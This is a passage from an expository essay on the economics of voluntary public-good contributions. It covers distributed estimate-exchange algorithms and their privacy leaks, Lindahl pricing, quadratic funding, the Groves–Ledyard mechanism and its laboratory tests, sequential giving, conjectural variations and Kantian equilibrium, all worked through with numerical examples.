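1. They average their estimate with their neighbours' estimates: $\hat T_i = \sum_j a_{ij} T_j$.
2. They move their gift a small step $s$ in the direction that raises their payoff. With the payoff $x \times G$ the slope is $w_i - g_i - G$, so the new gift is $g_i' = \max\{g_i + s(w_i - g_i - \hat T_i),\; 0\}$.
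3. They correct their estimate for their own change: $T_i' = \hat T_i + n(g_i' - g_i)$.

The weights $a_{ij}$ are zero for people who don't talk to each other. The weights each person uses add up to 1, and so do the weights put on each person's estimate. Averaging therefore never changes the sum of the estimates. The corrections keep the average estimate equal to the true total in every round, so once the estimates agree, they all equal the true total.

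Suppose participants 1, 2 and 3 live in a line and talk only to the person next door. Participant 2 gives all three estimates equal weight, and participants 1 and 3 put two thirds on their own estimate. With a step of 0.1:

| Round | Gifts | True total | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 4, 1.5 | 10.5 | 15, 12, 4.5 |
| 1 | 4.1, 3.35, 0.95 | 8.4 | 11.3, 8.55, 5.35 |
| 2 | 3.65, 2.98, 0.51 | 7.14 | 9.04, 7.28, 5.11 |
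| 4 | 3.36, 2.65, 0 | 6.01 | 7.13, 6.04, 4.85 |
| 6 | 3.37, 2.53, 0 | 5.90 | 6.49, 5.78, 5.43 |

The total is close to equilibrium after four rounds, but the individual contributions take about thirty rounds to come within 0.1 of their equilibrium values of 4 and 2.

*Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking Algorithm in Aggregative Games for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Dong, Ramchurn and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule of this form for robots that each want to be near their own target and near the middle of the group. The rule was tested in simulation and on physical robots. The proof requires strict monotonicity, which is Rosen's diagonal strict concavity with equal weights: $(h(g) - h(g')) \cdot (g - g') < 0$ for any two different lists of gifts, where $h$ again lists the payoff slopes. The running example satisfies this condition, but Allouch's group of six does not. So even when normal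 goods ensure a single equilibrium, the proof doesn't guarantee that neighbours who exchange estimates will find it.

### What the messages give away

Exchanging estimates can reveal one participant's income to another in as few as two messages. Suppose participant 1 begins with an estimate of 15, which means a gift of 5. Participant 2 can work out that participant 1's averaged estimate is 14, and then hears a second estimate of 11.3. The difference of −2.7 is three times the change in the gift, so the gift fell by 0.9. With a step of 0.1, the slope must have been −9, and solving $w_1 - 5 - 14 = -9$ gives an income of 10.

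The usual protection is differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's private data can change what an eavesdropper sees. Let $F$ and $F'$ be two versions of the group that differ in one person's payoff function, and $M$ the messages. The condition is

$$\Pr[M(F) \in O] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(F') \in O] + \delta$$

for every set $O$ of possible messages, and smaller values of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ mean more privacy. Participants can achieve this by adding random noise to their estimates, but the noise also makes it harder to find the equilibrium.

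*Dual Privacy Guarantees for Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Aggregative Games* (Meng and Ma, 2026) uses random rounding and random timing instead. A participant whose estimate is 11.3 might send 10 with probability 0.74 and 15 with probability 0.26, which averages 11.3. Participants also skip some rounds at random, and are more likely to send a message when their estimate has changed a lot since the last one. Earlier rounding schemes protected each round separately, so their privacy guarantee disappeared over unlimited rounds. Meng and Ma prove that their guarantee lasts if the rounding is coarse enough, and that contributions still converge to the exact equilibrium.

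Meng and Ma's guarantee applies to two versions of the same group only if their payoff functions behave alike near the equilibrium. An income of 11 instead of 10 changes participant 1's slope everywhere, so the guarantee doesn't cover the secret that participant 2 has just worked out.

Neighbours' private information is also often correlated, since people in similar houses often have similar incomes. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Privacy Guarantee for Nash Equilibrium Computation of Aggregative Games* that differential privacy can then understate the leak, because one household's messages are also evidence about the house next door. They instead measure how much the messages could improve an eavesdropper's best guess in the worst case. They construct correlated groups in which even the lowest possible leak on this measure exceeds the highest leak calculated using differential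 privacy.

### Neighbours who send false estimates

A participant who keeps sending a false estimate can mislead the others. If participant 3 sends 12 in every round, the other two estimates drift to 12, and participants 1 and 2 stop giving. If participant 3 always sends 4, participants 1 and 2 end up giving 6 and 4. The payoffs are then 40, 40 and 30, so all three do better than in equilibrium, where they get 36, 36 and 18.

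*Fast Distributed Algorithm for Aggregative Games in Malicious Environment* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considers participants who send arbitrary numbers. Each honest participant repeatedly receives a noisy signal of whether a neighbour is trustworthy, for example from the characteristics of a wireless transmission. Any one signal may be wrong, but on average the signals point the right way, so honest participants eventually identify which neighbours to trust. How long this takes depends mainly on the pair with the least informative signals, not on the size of the group. The honest participants must then remove the false numbers from their estimates, because otherwise the average estimate would no longer match the true total.

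Guo and colleagues prove that the honest participants reach their equilibrium if they can all still communicate with one another without going through a liar and the game satisfies a somewhat stronger form of the monotonicity condition. On a real road, there would be nothing like a wireless signature to expose participant 3.

### Why nobody can treat their own gift as negligible

Models of large populations often leave out each participant's effect on the aggregate. *Nonatomic Aggregative Games with Infinitely Many Types* (Jacquot and Wan, 2019) describes thirty million French households that divide their electricity use between peak and off-peak hours, where each household's effect on the price is small enough to leave out. An equilibrium in which everyone takes the aggregate as given is called a Wardrop equilibrium, after the researcher who first used it for road traffic.

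The shortcut works well for electricity. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Algorithm for Robust Wardrop Equilibrium in Uncertain Aggregative Congestion Games*, study costs of the form

$$p_i(x_i) + q(\sigma)\,x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is what participant $i$ uses, $p_i$ is a private cost, $\sigma$ is average use and $q(\sigma)$ is the price per unit. They show that the gap between the Wardrop and Nash equilibria shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{N}$ when the number of players $N$ grows. For example, let 1,000 car owners each get a benefit of $12x - x^2/2$ from charging and pay a price equal to average use. Taking the price as given, each would use 6 units. Counting their own effect on it, they would use 5.997. Either way they pay for every unit they use, and their own effect on the price is a minor correction.

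In a contribution game, the only reason to give is to raise the total, $G$. A participant who takes $G$ as fixed has a payoff of $(w_i - g_i) \times G$. Giving lowers this payoff whenever $G$ is positive, so the best gift is zero. The only Wardrop equilibrium, in which everyone takes $G$ as fixed, therefore has a total of 0.

The Nash and Wardrop predictions still differ in a large group. If 1,000 households each have an income of 8, each gives 0.008 in the Nash equilibrium and nothing in the Wardrop equilibrium. These gifts are almost the same, but they total 7.99 in the Nash equilibrium and 0 in the Wardrop equilibrium, and each household's payoff is about 64 in the first and 0 in the second.

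Anyone who copies a formula from the work on exchanging estimates can make the same mistake. Guo and colleagues write each player's slope as a derivative with the aggregate held fixed. For the payoff $x \times G$ that slope is $-G$, so participants who followed it would reduce every gift to zero. The slope in the second step above, $w_i - g_i - G$, also includes the $w_i - g_i$ that a participant gains because their own gift raises the total.

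How a participant reads the number on the noticeboard also matters. If they take "6" as a guarantee that the total will be 6 whatever they do, they should give nothing rather than $r_i(6)$.

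## Can the funding rule be changed so that self-interest gives the efficient total?

In the plain contribution game, each contributor stops giving when their own marginal rate of substitution falls to 1, the full cost of a unit. Efficiency instead requires the whole group's rates to add up to 1, so a designer has to change each person's cost of an extra unit so that these costs sum to 1.

### Personal prices

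The economist Erik Lindahl proposed the oldest such rule in 1919. Participant $i$ pays a fixed share $p_i$ of the cost of every unit and says what total they would like. They want more until their marginal rate of substitution equals $p_i$. If the shares add up to 1 and everybody asks for the same total, the marginal rates of substitution also add up to 1. Economists call this outcome a Lindahl equilibrium.

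With the payoff $x \times G$, the condition is $(w_i - p_iG)/G = p_i$, so participant $i$ asks for $G = w_i/(2p_i)$. In the running example, if each participant's share of the cost equals their share of the group's income, $p_i = w_i/21$, all three ask for 10.5, the efficient total, and pay 5, 4 and 1.5.

Buchholz, Cornes and Peters (2006), in *Existence, Uniqueness and Some Comparative Statics for Ratio- and Lindahl Equilibria*, find such prices by a method close to the replacement function. For each total $G$, they work out the price at which each person would ask for exactly that total, here $w_i/(2G)$, and add up the prices. The sum, $21/(2G)$, falls as $G$ rises and equals 1 only at $G = 10.5$, so there is only one equilibrium. They also show that a newcomer raises the total and benefits everyone already there. A fourth household with an income of 5, which gave nothing in the plain game,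 raises the total here to 13, and participant 1 still pays 5.

However, the organiser has to know the participants' incomes and tastes. Groves and Ledyard (1977) show in *Optimal Allocation of Public Goods* that people have a reason to understate what they would pay, because a lower report reduces their price on every unit. Suppose the organiser asks for incomes and participants 2 and 3 answer truthfully. If participant 1 reports an income of 4.5 instead of the true 10, the total falls to 7.75, but participant 1 pays only 2.25 and their payoff rises from 52.5 to 60.1.

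If all three do this, the scheme does not raise the total. Someone who reports an income of $r_i$ pays $r_i/2$, so choosing a report is the same as choosing a contribution in the plain game. In equilibrium the three report 8, 4 and 0, and the total, which is half the sum of the reports, is 6 again.

Neighbours who know each other well can set the prices themselves. Ley describes a game by Danziger and Schnytzer in which two people first choose what share of each other's gifts to subsidise, and then contribute. Every equilibrium in which both correctly foresee the second stage is a Lindahl allocation. If participants 1 and 2 were alone on the road, participant 2 could pay 4/9 of participant 1's gifts and participant 1 could pay 5/9 of participant 2's. Participant 1 would then pay 5/9 of every unit and participant 2 would pay 4/9, whoever gave it, and the total would be 9 instead of 6.

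### Quadratic funding

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, propose a rule under which the organiser doesn't need to know anybody's income or tastes. If person $i$ gives $c_i$, the project receives

$$F = \Big(\sum_i \sqrt{c_i}\Big)^2.$$

*Some thoughts on quadratic funding* explains the formula with a picture. Each gift is a square whose area is the amount given, and the squares sit corner to corner along a diagonal. The project receives an amount equal to the area of the smallest square that encloses them all, and an outside fund pays the part the gifts don't cover.

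Let $V_i(F)$ be what the project is worth to person $i$ in money, so that the payoff is $V_i(F) - c_i$. One more unit from $i$ raises $F$ by $\sqrt{F}/\sqrt{c_i}$. The first-order condition is therefore $V_i'(F)\sqrt{F}/\sqrt{c_i} = 1$, or

$$\sqrt{c_i} = V_i'(F)\,\sqrt{F}.$$

Now add this up over everyone. The left sides sum to $\sqrt{F}$, which cancels, and what remains is

$$\sum_i V_i'(F) = 1.$$

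The personal price of a unit of $F$ is $\sqrt{c_i}/\sqrt{F}$, and these prices add up to 1 whatever people give. Each person gives until their marginal benefit from $F$ equals their personal price, so the marginal benefits also add up to 1, which is Samuelson's efficiency condition.

Take the earlier example in which participants 1, 2 and 3 have the benefit $2\theta_i\sqrt{F}$, with $\theta$ equal to 3, 2 and 1. Since $V_i' = \theta_i/\sqrt{F}$, the condition becomes $\sqrt{c_i} = \theta_i$:

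| Participant | $\theta$ | Gives | Payoff | Payoff in the plain game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 20 | 12 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 6 |

The project receives $(3 + 2 + 1)^2 = 36$, compared with 9 when the gifts were added together. The three contributors give 14 in total and the outside fund adds 22. Even after subtracting the fund's 22, the combined payoff is 36, up from 27.

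Each gift is also a dominant strategy. With $s_i = \sqrt{c_i}$, the payoff is $2\theta_i(s_i + S_{-i}) - s_i^2$, where $S_{-i}$ is the sum of the others' square roots. The others' gifts only add a constant, so participant 1 does best by giving 9 whatever the others give. This depends on the square-root benefit and fails for most other benefit functions.

### Who pays for the outside fund

The fund's share grows quickly with the number of givers. If a hundred people give 1 each, the project receives 10,000, of which 9,900 comes from the fund. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (Pasquini, 2020) studied Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform that used the rule to fund open-source software, and found that its matching money ran out early in each funding round.

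In the example above, the three participants couldn't have paid for the project themselves, because 36 is more than their combined income of 21. If they have to cover the gap through taxes, they also change what they give. When each pays a third of the gap and takes this into account, participant $i$'s best choice is $\sqrt{c_i} = \theta_i - S_{-i}/3$, or zero if that is negative. Participant 1 gives 6.9, participant 2 gives 1.3 and participant 3 gives nothing, and the project receives 14.1. This is better than 9 but far below 36, and each participant again needs to know what the others give.

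Buterin and colleagues reply that people will ignore the cost if a philanthropist bears it. They also expect little harm when a project benefits a small part of a large society, since each contributor then pays a tiny share of the tax. If the fund is limited, they suggest mixing the two rules:

$$F = \alpha\Big(\sum_i \sqrt{c_i}\Big)^2 + (1 - \alpha)\sum_i c_i.$$

The organiser lowers $\alpha$ until the fund has enough money to cover its payments. With $\alpha$ at one half, the project in the example receives 17.7, of which the fund pays 7.2. For projects with many small givers, the marginal benefits add up to about $1/\alpha$ instead of 1, so all such projects fall short of the efficient total to about the same degree.

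### False names and real friends

If participant 1 gives 4.5 under each of two names instead of 9 under one, the project receives 52.5 instead of 36. A fraudster who also owns the project can take the money. Buterin and colleagues consider someone who gives $x$ under each of twenty names when $\alpha$ is 0.1. This person pays $20x$ and gets back $40x$ from the quadratic part of the formula. The paper concludes that fraud is profitable only with more than $1/\alpha$ names, here ten, but this leaves out the other part of the formula, which returns another $18x$. With that included, the fraudster profits even with two names.

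They consider identity checks essential, along with audits and large fines for small groups that attract a lot of money. Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* describes a late 2025 round that matched only gifts of more than a dollar from donors who had passed an identity check.

Real people can collude too, but each has a reason to cheat the others. Suppose a hundred people give \$1,000 each to a project they own together, and $\alpha$ is again 0.1. Counting only the quadratic part, the project receives \$1,000,000 and each member's share is \$10,000. A member who secretly gives nothing saves \$1,000 and loses only \$199 of that share. The group therefore needs a way to monitor its members.

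Friendship between contributors also distorts the result, even when they cannot monitor each other. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) proves that quadratic funding gives a project too much if contributors care about one another. If participant 2 counts half of participant 3's benefit as their own, participant 2 gives 6.25 instead of 4, and the project receives 42.25, more than the efficient 36. In the plain game, such concern for others tends to help.

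When the fund is fixed, the extra money comes at the expense of other projects. Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteer managers of Gitcoin rounds, and six complained that the rule favoured the most popular projects. Miller and colleagues' replacement rule, which gives less weight to support from donors who are connected to each other, had distributed over \$4 million by 2025. According to MathildaDV's *Q1 2026 Budget Report* (2026), Gitcoin has since decided to end its grants programme and move to a target of one-to-one matching. Others still use quadratic funding, including in a round for 134 projects that ended in May 2026 (EtherWorld, *Ethereum Security QF Round Closes With Record 637 ETH Matching Pool*, 2026).

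### When contributors can't predict the total

*Quadratic Funding with Incomplete Information* (Freitas and Maldonado, 2022) shows that when people don't know each other's valuations, quadratic funding is efficient only in special cases. For example, it is never efficient when people can't be sure the project is worth funding at all, because that depends on valuations nobody can see in full. Buterin and colleagues assumed complete information but thought their efficiency result didn't depend heavily on it.

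Suppose participant 2's benefit is $\ln F$, and participant 1's is either $\ln F$ or $2\ln F$ with equal chance, but only participant 1 knows which. The efficient amount is 2 in the first case and 3 in the second. If participant 2 knew which case applied, they would give 0.50 in the first or 0.33 in the second. Since they don't, they give 0.42 either way, and the project receives 1.89 or 3.15. The expected loss is small, about a fifteenth of what it would be if a planner who knew only the odds chose 2.5.

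In larger groups the comparison is less favourable. Freitas and Maldonado calculated the losses for up to 200 people, each of whom values the project at one of two levels. With logarithmic benefits, the rule's advantage over the planner shrinks towards zero as the group grows. If the marginal benefit falls faster, in proportion to $F^{-1.5}$, the rule's loss is nearly four times the planner's at 200 people. The rule causes no loss with the square-root benefits in the table above, because nobody's gift depends on anyone else's. They suggest checking for this independence in practice by observing whether people change their gifts when others do.

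### The Groves–Ledyard rule

Groves and Ledyard found a rule that needs no outside money. Each participant sends a request $m_i$, which may be negative, for an amount to add to what the others ask for. The total is the sum of the requests, and participant $i$ pays

$$p_i\,G + \frac{\gamma}{2}\left[\frac{n-1}{n}(m_i - \mu_i)^2 - \sigma_i^2\right].$$

The first term is a fixed share of the cost, and the shares add up to 1. In the brackets, $\mu_i$ is the average of the others' requests and $\sigma_i^2$ is their variance. A participant pays a penalty for departing from that average and gets a rebate when the others' requests differ. With at least three people, the penalties and rebates cancel exactly, so the payments always cover the cost.

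Participant $i$ can't affect the rebate, so one more unit costs them

$$p_i + \gamma\left(m_i - \frac{G}{n}\right).$$

The group's marginal costs add up to $1 + \gamma(G - G) = 1$. Each person sets their marginal rate of substitution equal to their own marginal cost, so these rates also add up to 1 and the total is efficient.

If the three participants with incomes 10, 8 and 3 have cost shares of $w_i/21$ and the payoff $x \times G$, each requests 3.5, so the total is 10.5 and nobody pays a penalty. Participant 1 no longer gains by asking for less. With $\gamma = 1$, a request of 2.5 would lower their payoff from 52.5 to 48.9. Other shares would also lead to 10.5, provided everyone could afford to pay, but with equal shares participant 3 would owe about 3.5 out of an income of 3.

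The rule changes incentives, but a participant still has to predict the average request. (The variance also matters if, as here, the payment affects how much they value another unit.)

### Testing it in the laboratory

Chen and Plott (1996), in *The Groves-Ledyard mechanism*, tested whether people find this equilibrium. They ran four sessions at Caltech, each with five students who played 25 paid rounds with $\gamma = 1$ and about as many with $\gamma = 100$, in varying order. In each round, the students had payoff tables and simultaneously chose whole-number requests from −2 to 6, then saw the total and the variance of the others' requests. Each unit of the public good cost 5 francs (the laboratory's currency), split equally among the five students. The efficient total was 5.

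| Subject | Value of another unit at a total of 5 | Equilibrium request, $\gamma = 1$ | Equilibrium request, $\gamma = 100$ | Chose it, $\gamma = 1$ | Chose it, $\gamma = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 39% | 71% |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 41% | 91% |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 31% | 90% |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 30% | 74% |

With the low penalty, subjects made their equilibrium request 38 percent of the time on average, the group total was exactly 5 in 28 percent of rounds, and efficiency was 91.1 percent. With the high penalty, these figures were 80, 47 and 97.7 percent.

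The efficiency figures are weak evidence about free riding. With these valuations, subjects 4 and 5 would each want a total of 4.17 even if they had to pay the full 5 francs a unit, so the plain game would already yield about 97 percent of the possible gain. The equilibrium requests are better evidence, but the high penalty made them easier to find. All five requests were the same, and a subject one unit away from the others' average paid a penalty of 40 francs, compared with 0.4 francs under the low penalty.

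The high penalty also helps by removing the cause of the cycles described in the previous section. Under the low penalty, four of the five subjects should lower their request by 0.44 to 0.77 for each extra unit the others request. If all five always chose their best response to the last round, their errors would change sign and grow by about 43 percent each round. Under the high penalty, each subject should raise their request by 0.20 to 0.25 for each extra unit from the others, because staying close to the average matters more than the total. The errors would then shrink by about 11 percent each round.

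Economists call a game supermodular when, as here, nobody's best response falls as the others' choices rise. In Chen and Plott's game, this requires $\gamma$ to be at least 18. *When Does Learning in Games Generate Convergence to Nash Equilibria?* (Chen and Gazzale, 2004) tested the effect of supermodularity in a different game. Play converged much better when the game was supermodular or nearly so than when it was far from it, so a designer doesn't have to meet the threshold exactly.

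The threshold rises in proportion to the number of participants, which may explain why large groups seemed to be a problem. *Are Groves–Ledyard Equilibria Attainable?* (1983) gives an example suggesting that a large group would have trouble reaching the equilibrium. In simulations by Arifovic and Ledyard, however, artificial learners converged equally well in groups of any size if the penalty grew in proportion to group size.

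Even with a higher penalty, the organiser needs the power to make people pay, because some would rather stay out. Subject 1, for example, lost 1 franc for every unit of the public good and would also pay 6.67 francs towards it in the low-penalty equilibrium.

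## Is it right to take the others' contributions as fixed?

A best response takes the neighbours' gifts as given. On a real road, the neighbours might see participant 1's gift and change theirs, or participant 1 might believe they will. Participant 1 might also reason about what everyone should give, or might enjoy giving.

### When one person gives first

Suppose participant 1 puts money into a glass jar before the others choose. Participant 2 sees the amount, $g_1$, and replies with $(8 - g_1)/2$. Participant 3 gives nothing, because the total stays above 3. The total is then

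$$G = g_1 + \frac{8 - g_1}{2} = 4 + \frac{g_1}{2},$$

so a unit from participant 1 adds only half a unit to the pool. Participant 1's payoff, $(10 - g_1)(4 + g_1/2)$, is highest when participant 1 gives 1.

| Who gives first | Participant 1 gives | Participant 2 gives | Total | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (sealed envelopes) | 4 | 2 | 6 | 36, 36, 18 |
| Participant 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 40.5, 20.3, 13.5 |
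| Participant 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 25, 40, 15 |
| Participant 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 36, 36, 18 |

Varian proved in 1994 that with two people the total is never higher when they give in turn than when they give at the same time. Ley proves the same result with a diagram and adds that the follower gives at least as much as if both gave at once. A leader who gives one unit less than at the Nash equilibrium keeps the whole unit, while the total falls only by the part the follower doesn't replace.

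The leader's advantage depends on the jar being visible. If participant 1 gives 1 in a sealed envelope, participant 2 still gives 2, the total is 3, and participant 1's payoff falls from its equilibrium value of 36 to 27. The leader must also be unable to add money later. After giving 1 and seeing participant 2 give 3.5, participant 1 would like to put in another 2.25. If participant 2 knows that participant 1 can add more, participant 2 gives nothing and waits for participant 1 to raise the total to 5, which leaves participant 1 with a payoff of 25.

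With the payoff $2\theta_i\sqrt{G} - g_i$, the order matters even more. Participant 1, whose $\theta$ is 3, wants a total of 9, and participant 2, whose $\theta$ is 2, wants 4. If participant 1 goes first, participant 1 gives nothing, participant 2 gives 4, and the total falls from 9 to 4. If participant 2 goes first, the total is still 9. An organiser who wants a large total should therefore let the person who cares less go first. Varian found that an auction for the first place can produce this order. Going first instead of second raises participant 2's payoff by 8, from 4 to 12, but raises participant 1's by only 3.

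*Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* (2009) tested this model in the laboratory with pairs of players and confirmed that totals are lower when people give in turn. But some followers gave less than their best response to punish a leader who had given little, and leaders gave more as a result. *Endogenous Move Structure and Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (2010) found that when players could choose when to give, they avoided the order in which the person who values the good most commits to a small gift.

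Bag and Roy showed that private information can reverse Varian's result. A leader who doesn't know how much the follower values the road is more cautious about relying on them to pay for it. Suppose each of two neighbours is equally likely to care about the road or not, and only they know which. To someone who cares, one more unit is worth $(100 - G^2)/37.5$ until the total, $G$, reaches 10, and nothing after that. Each unit costs 1, so such a person wants a total of 7.91.

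A leader who knew that the follower cared would give nothing. Without that knowledge, a leader who cares gives 5. At that point another unit is worth 2, but it makes a difference only if the follower doesn't care, because a follower who does will raise the total to 7.91 anyway. With sealed envelopes, a person who cares also gives 5, so the difference comes entirely from the follower's ability to see the gift:

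| Who cares | Total with sealed envelopes | Total if one gives first |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 10 | 7.91 |
| Only the leader | 5 | 5 |
| Only the follower | 5 | 7.91 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 5 | 5.20 |

This doesn't happen with every benefit function. If the benefit is $2\theta\sqrt{G}$, and $\theta$ is 0 or 3 with equal chance, the average total contribution is 6.56 with sealed envelopes and 5.06 when one person gives first.

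Going first can also help when only the leader knows how good the project is. In Potters et al. (2005), followers copy the leader's choice, so a self-interested leader contributes whenever the project is worth funding.

### Expecting a reaction that can't happen yet

Some economists have kept simultaneous choices but dropped the assumption that each person expects the others to stay put. Let $e$ be the amount participant $i$ expects the others to add for each unit $i$ adds. Economists call this belief a conjectural variation. A unit from $i$ then seems to raise the total by $1 + e$, so the first-order condition becomes

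$$\frac{\partial u_i/\partial G}{\partial u_i/\partial x_i} = \frac{1}{1 + e}.$$

The Nash assumption is $e = 0$. Someone who expects the others to cut back by half a unit has $e = -1/2$, and contributes only while they would give up at least 2 units of private consumption for one more unit of the public good. With the payoff $x \times G$, the replacement function is

$$r_i(G) = \max\left\{w_i - \frac{G}{1+e},\; 0\right\},$$

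and the contributions still have to add up to $G$. In the running example participant 3 gives nothing in any of these cases:

| Participant 1's $e$ | Participant 2's $e$ | Total | Payoff of participant 1 | Payoff of participant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 36 | 36 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 7.2 | 25.9 | 51.8 |
| −1/2 | 0 | 4.5 | 40.5 | 20.3 |
| −1/2 | −1/2 | 3.6 | 25.9 | 25.9 |

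According to Faias and colleagues, Cornes and Sandler showed in 1985 that the total is above the Nash level if everyone expects the others to match part of an increase. Faias and colleagues also report Dasgupta and Itaya's finding that moving income between contributors still leaves the total unchanged, provided each person's $e$ is constant. In the replacement function, $e$ affects only the amount a contributor keeps.

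The fourth row of the table shows the same outcome as if participant 1 had given first. This is because participant 1's belief matches how participant 2 would respond to a visible gift, and participant 2 adjusts to what participant 1 gives as a result. Participant 1 gains from this pessimistic belief as long as participant 2 isn't pessimistic too.

Sugden (1985), in *Consistent conjectures and voluntary contributions to public goods*, objected that optimistic beliefs of this kind don't survive a consistency test. A conjecture is consistent if it equals the response that the other person's own best choice implies. If participant 2 holds the conjecture $e$, solving participant 2's first-order condition gives

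$$g_2 = \frac{8(1+e) - g_1}{2 + e},$$

so participant 2 would cut back by $1/(2+e)$ for each unit participant 1 adds. If both start with $e = 0$, the implied response is −1/2. If both adopt −1/2 as their conjecture, the implied response is −2/3, and if they adopt that, it is −3/4. The total falls from 6 to 3.6, then 2.57, then 2. The conjecture is consistent only when

$$e = -\frac{1}{2+e}, \quad\text{or}\quad (e+1)^2 = 0,$$

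which means $e = -1$. Each person then believes that the other will cancel out any gift, so nobody gives and every payoff is zero. Sugden argues that consistent conjectures lead to this result under most reasonable assumptions. He considered the Nash version inconsistent with observed behaviour too, and concluded that dropping its assumption about beliefs made the problem worse.

The consistency test is based on what participant 2 would do after learning that participant 1 had given more. With sealed envelopes, participant 2 doesn't learn this in time to respond, so the actual response is zero, and $e = 0$ is the correct belief about how changing one's own gift will affect the other's. If the neighbours do this every year, participant 1 may reasonably expect a reaction next year. A model of that has to include later years, because a reaction next year is worth less than one today and can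 depend on more than one gift.

Faias and colleagues consider the conjectural approach arbitrary for similar reasons. If contributions don't fit the Nash prediction, they would rather reconsider what people want or which social rules people follow.

### Asking what everyone should give

The economist John Roemer keeps self-interested payoffs but changes how people choose. In the simplest version, people are in identical positions and each asks, "What action would I most like all of us to take?" Suppose three people each have an income of 12 and the payoff $x \times G$. If all give the same amount $g$, each gets $(12 - g) \times 3g$, which is highest when $g = 6$. The total is then 18 and each person gets 108. In the Nash equilibrium, each gives 3 and gets 81.

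People with different incomes can't sensibly all give the same amount, so Roemer (2010), in *Kantian Equilibrium*, has each person imagine everyone changing their gift by the same factor, $\lambda$. A set of contributions is a Kantian equilibrium if nobody would like such a change. For participant $i$ in the running example, the payoff after the change would be

$$(w_i - \lambda g_i) \times \lambda G.$$

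Setting its slope at $\lambda = 1$ to zero gives $w_i - g_i = g_i$, so everyone gives half their income. The gifts are 5, 4 and 1.5, which add up to the efficient total of 10.5.

For payoffs in general, the same step gives

$$\frac{\partial u_i/\partial G}{\partial u_i/\partial x_i} = \frac{g_i}{G}.$$

Each person's marginal rate of substitution equals their share of the total. The shares add up to 1, so the rates do too, and that is Samuelson's condition for efficiency. The share does the job of Lindahl's personal price, and Roemer and Silvestre (2023), in *Kant and Lindahl*, show that the two approaches are fundamentally equivalent. (Everyone giving nothing also passes Roemer's test, because any multiple of zero is zero, but that outcome isn't efficient.)

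Roemer (2015), in *How we cooperate … perhaps*, argues that people can cooperate without caring about each other. Two people who build a house together, for example, may each want only a place to live. If they see that they are in the same position and have the same interests, each serves their own interest by asking what both should do. Roemer doubts that large cooperative projects could last if everyone treated the others' behaviour as fixed.

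But if the others reason this way, participant 1 can do better by not doing so. Giving 2.25 instead of 5 brings participant 1 the same gain as understating their income under Lindahl's prices. Because the envelopes are sealed, giving half one's income doesn't cause anyone else to do so. Kantian reasoning therefore needs trust, or some way to detect people who don't follow it. Roemer (2012), in *Kantian Optimization, Social Ethos, and Pareto Efficiency*, acknowledges that economists may find it utopian. He replies that there is some evidence of such behaviour, and that groups which practise it could outcompete others because their outcomes are efficient.

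Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization*, propose a more cautious rule, in which Kantians scale only the part of each contribution above the Nash level. For example, if two neighbours each have a cost of $g^2/8$ for working $g$ hours and gain half a unit for every hour either of them works, the dominant strategy is 2 hours. A Kantian who scales whole contributions works 3.24 hours beside a neighbour who works 2, and two such Kantians work 4 hours each. Under the cautious rule, a neighbour who works 2 hours contributes nothing above the Nash level, so there is nothing to scale and the Kantian also works 2 hours. Two Kantians still work 4 hours each if they settle on the better of the two outcomes that satisfy the rule.

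| Payoff, leaving out income | Facing a Kantian | Facing a self-interested neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Kantian who scales whole gifts | 2 | 1.31 |
| Self-interested neighbour | 2.12 | 1.5 |
| Kantian under the cautious rule | 2 | 1.5 |
| Self-interested neighbour | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In the upper two rows, with whole gifts, the self-interested neighbour does better in both cases, so Kantians would die out if successful behaviour spread. In the lower two, under the cautious rule, Kantians do at least as well as anyone else. However, the Kantian has to know which kind of neighbour they are facing, which they can't tell when contributions are in sealed envelopes.

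Even people who trust each other may disagree about whether to start giving half their income, since participant 3 is worse off when everyone does this than in the Nash equilibrium. For two people with the payoff $x \times G$, Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality*, calculate that the poorer one gains from this only if the richer one has less than 1.25 times their income. If participants 1 and 2 were alone on the road, they would be exactly at this limit, so participant 1's payoff would rise from 36 to 45 and participant 2's would stay at 36.

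If participant 1's income were 11, participant 2 would refuse a deal in which both give half their income, because participant 2's payoff would fall from 40.1 to 38. Participant 1 could win agreement by first giving participant 2 one unit of income. If both then give half of their new incomes, 10 and 9, their payoffs are 47.5 and 42.8, and both gain. Nishimura (2025), in *Kantian Equilibrium, Income Inequality, and Global Public Goods*, finds a similar obstacle in a model of global pollution, where the Lindahl allocation may leave some worse off than voluntary contributions do.

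The neighbours also have to agree on what to scale. If participants 1 and 2 imagine everyone scaling their private consumption instead of their gifts, the test requires only that they keep 9 between them. If each keeps 4.5, each gets 40.5. Participant 1 would then rather scale gifts and get 45, while participant 2 would rather scale consumption, since scaling gifts gives participant 2 36. Any other split of the 9 that they can afford also passes the test, so they would have to bargain over the split.

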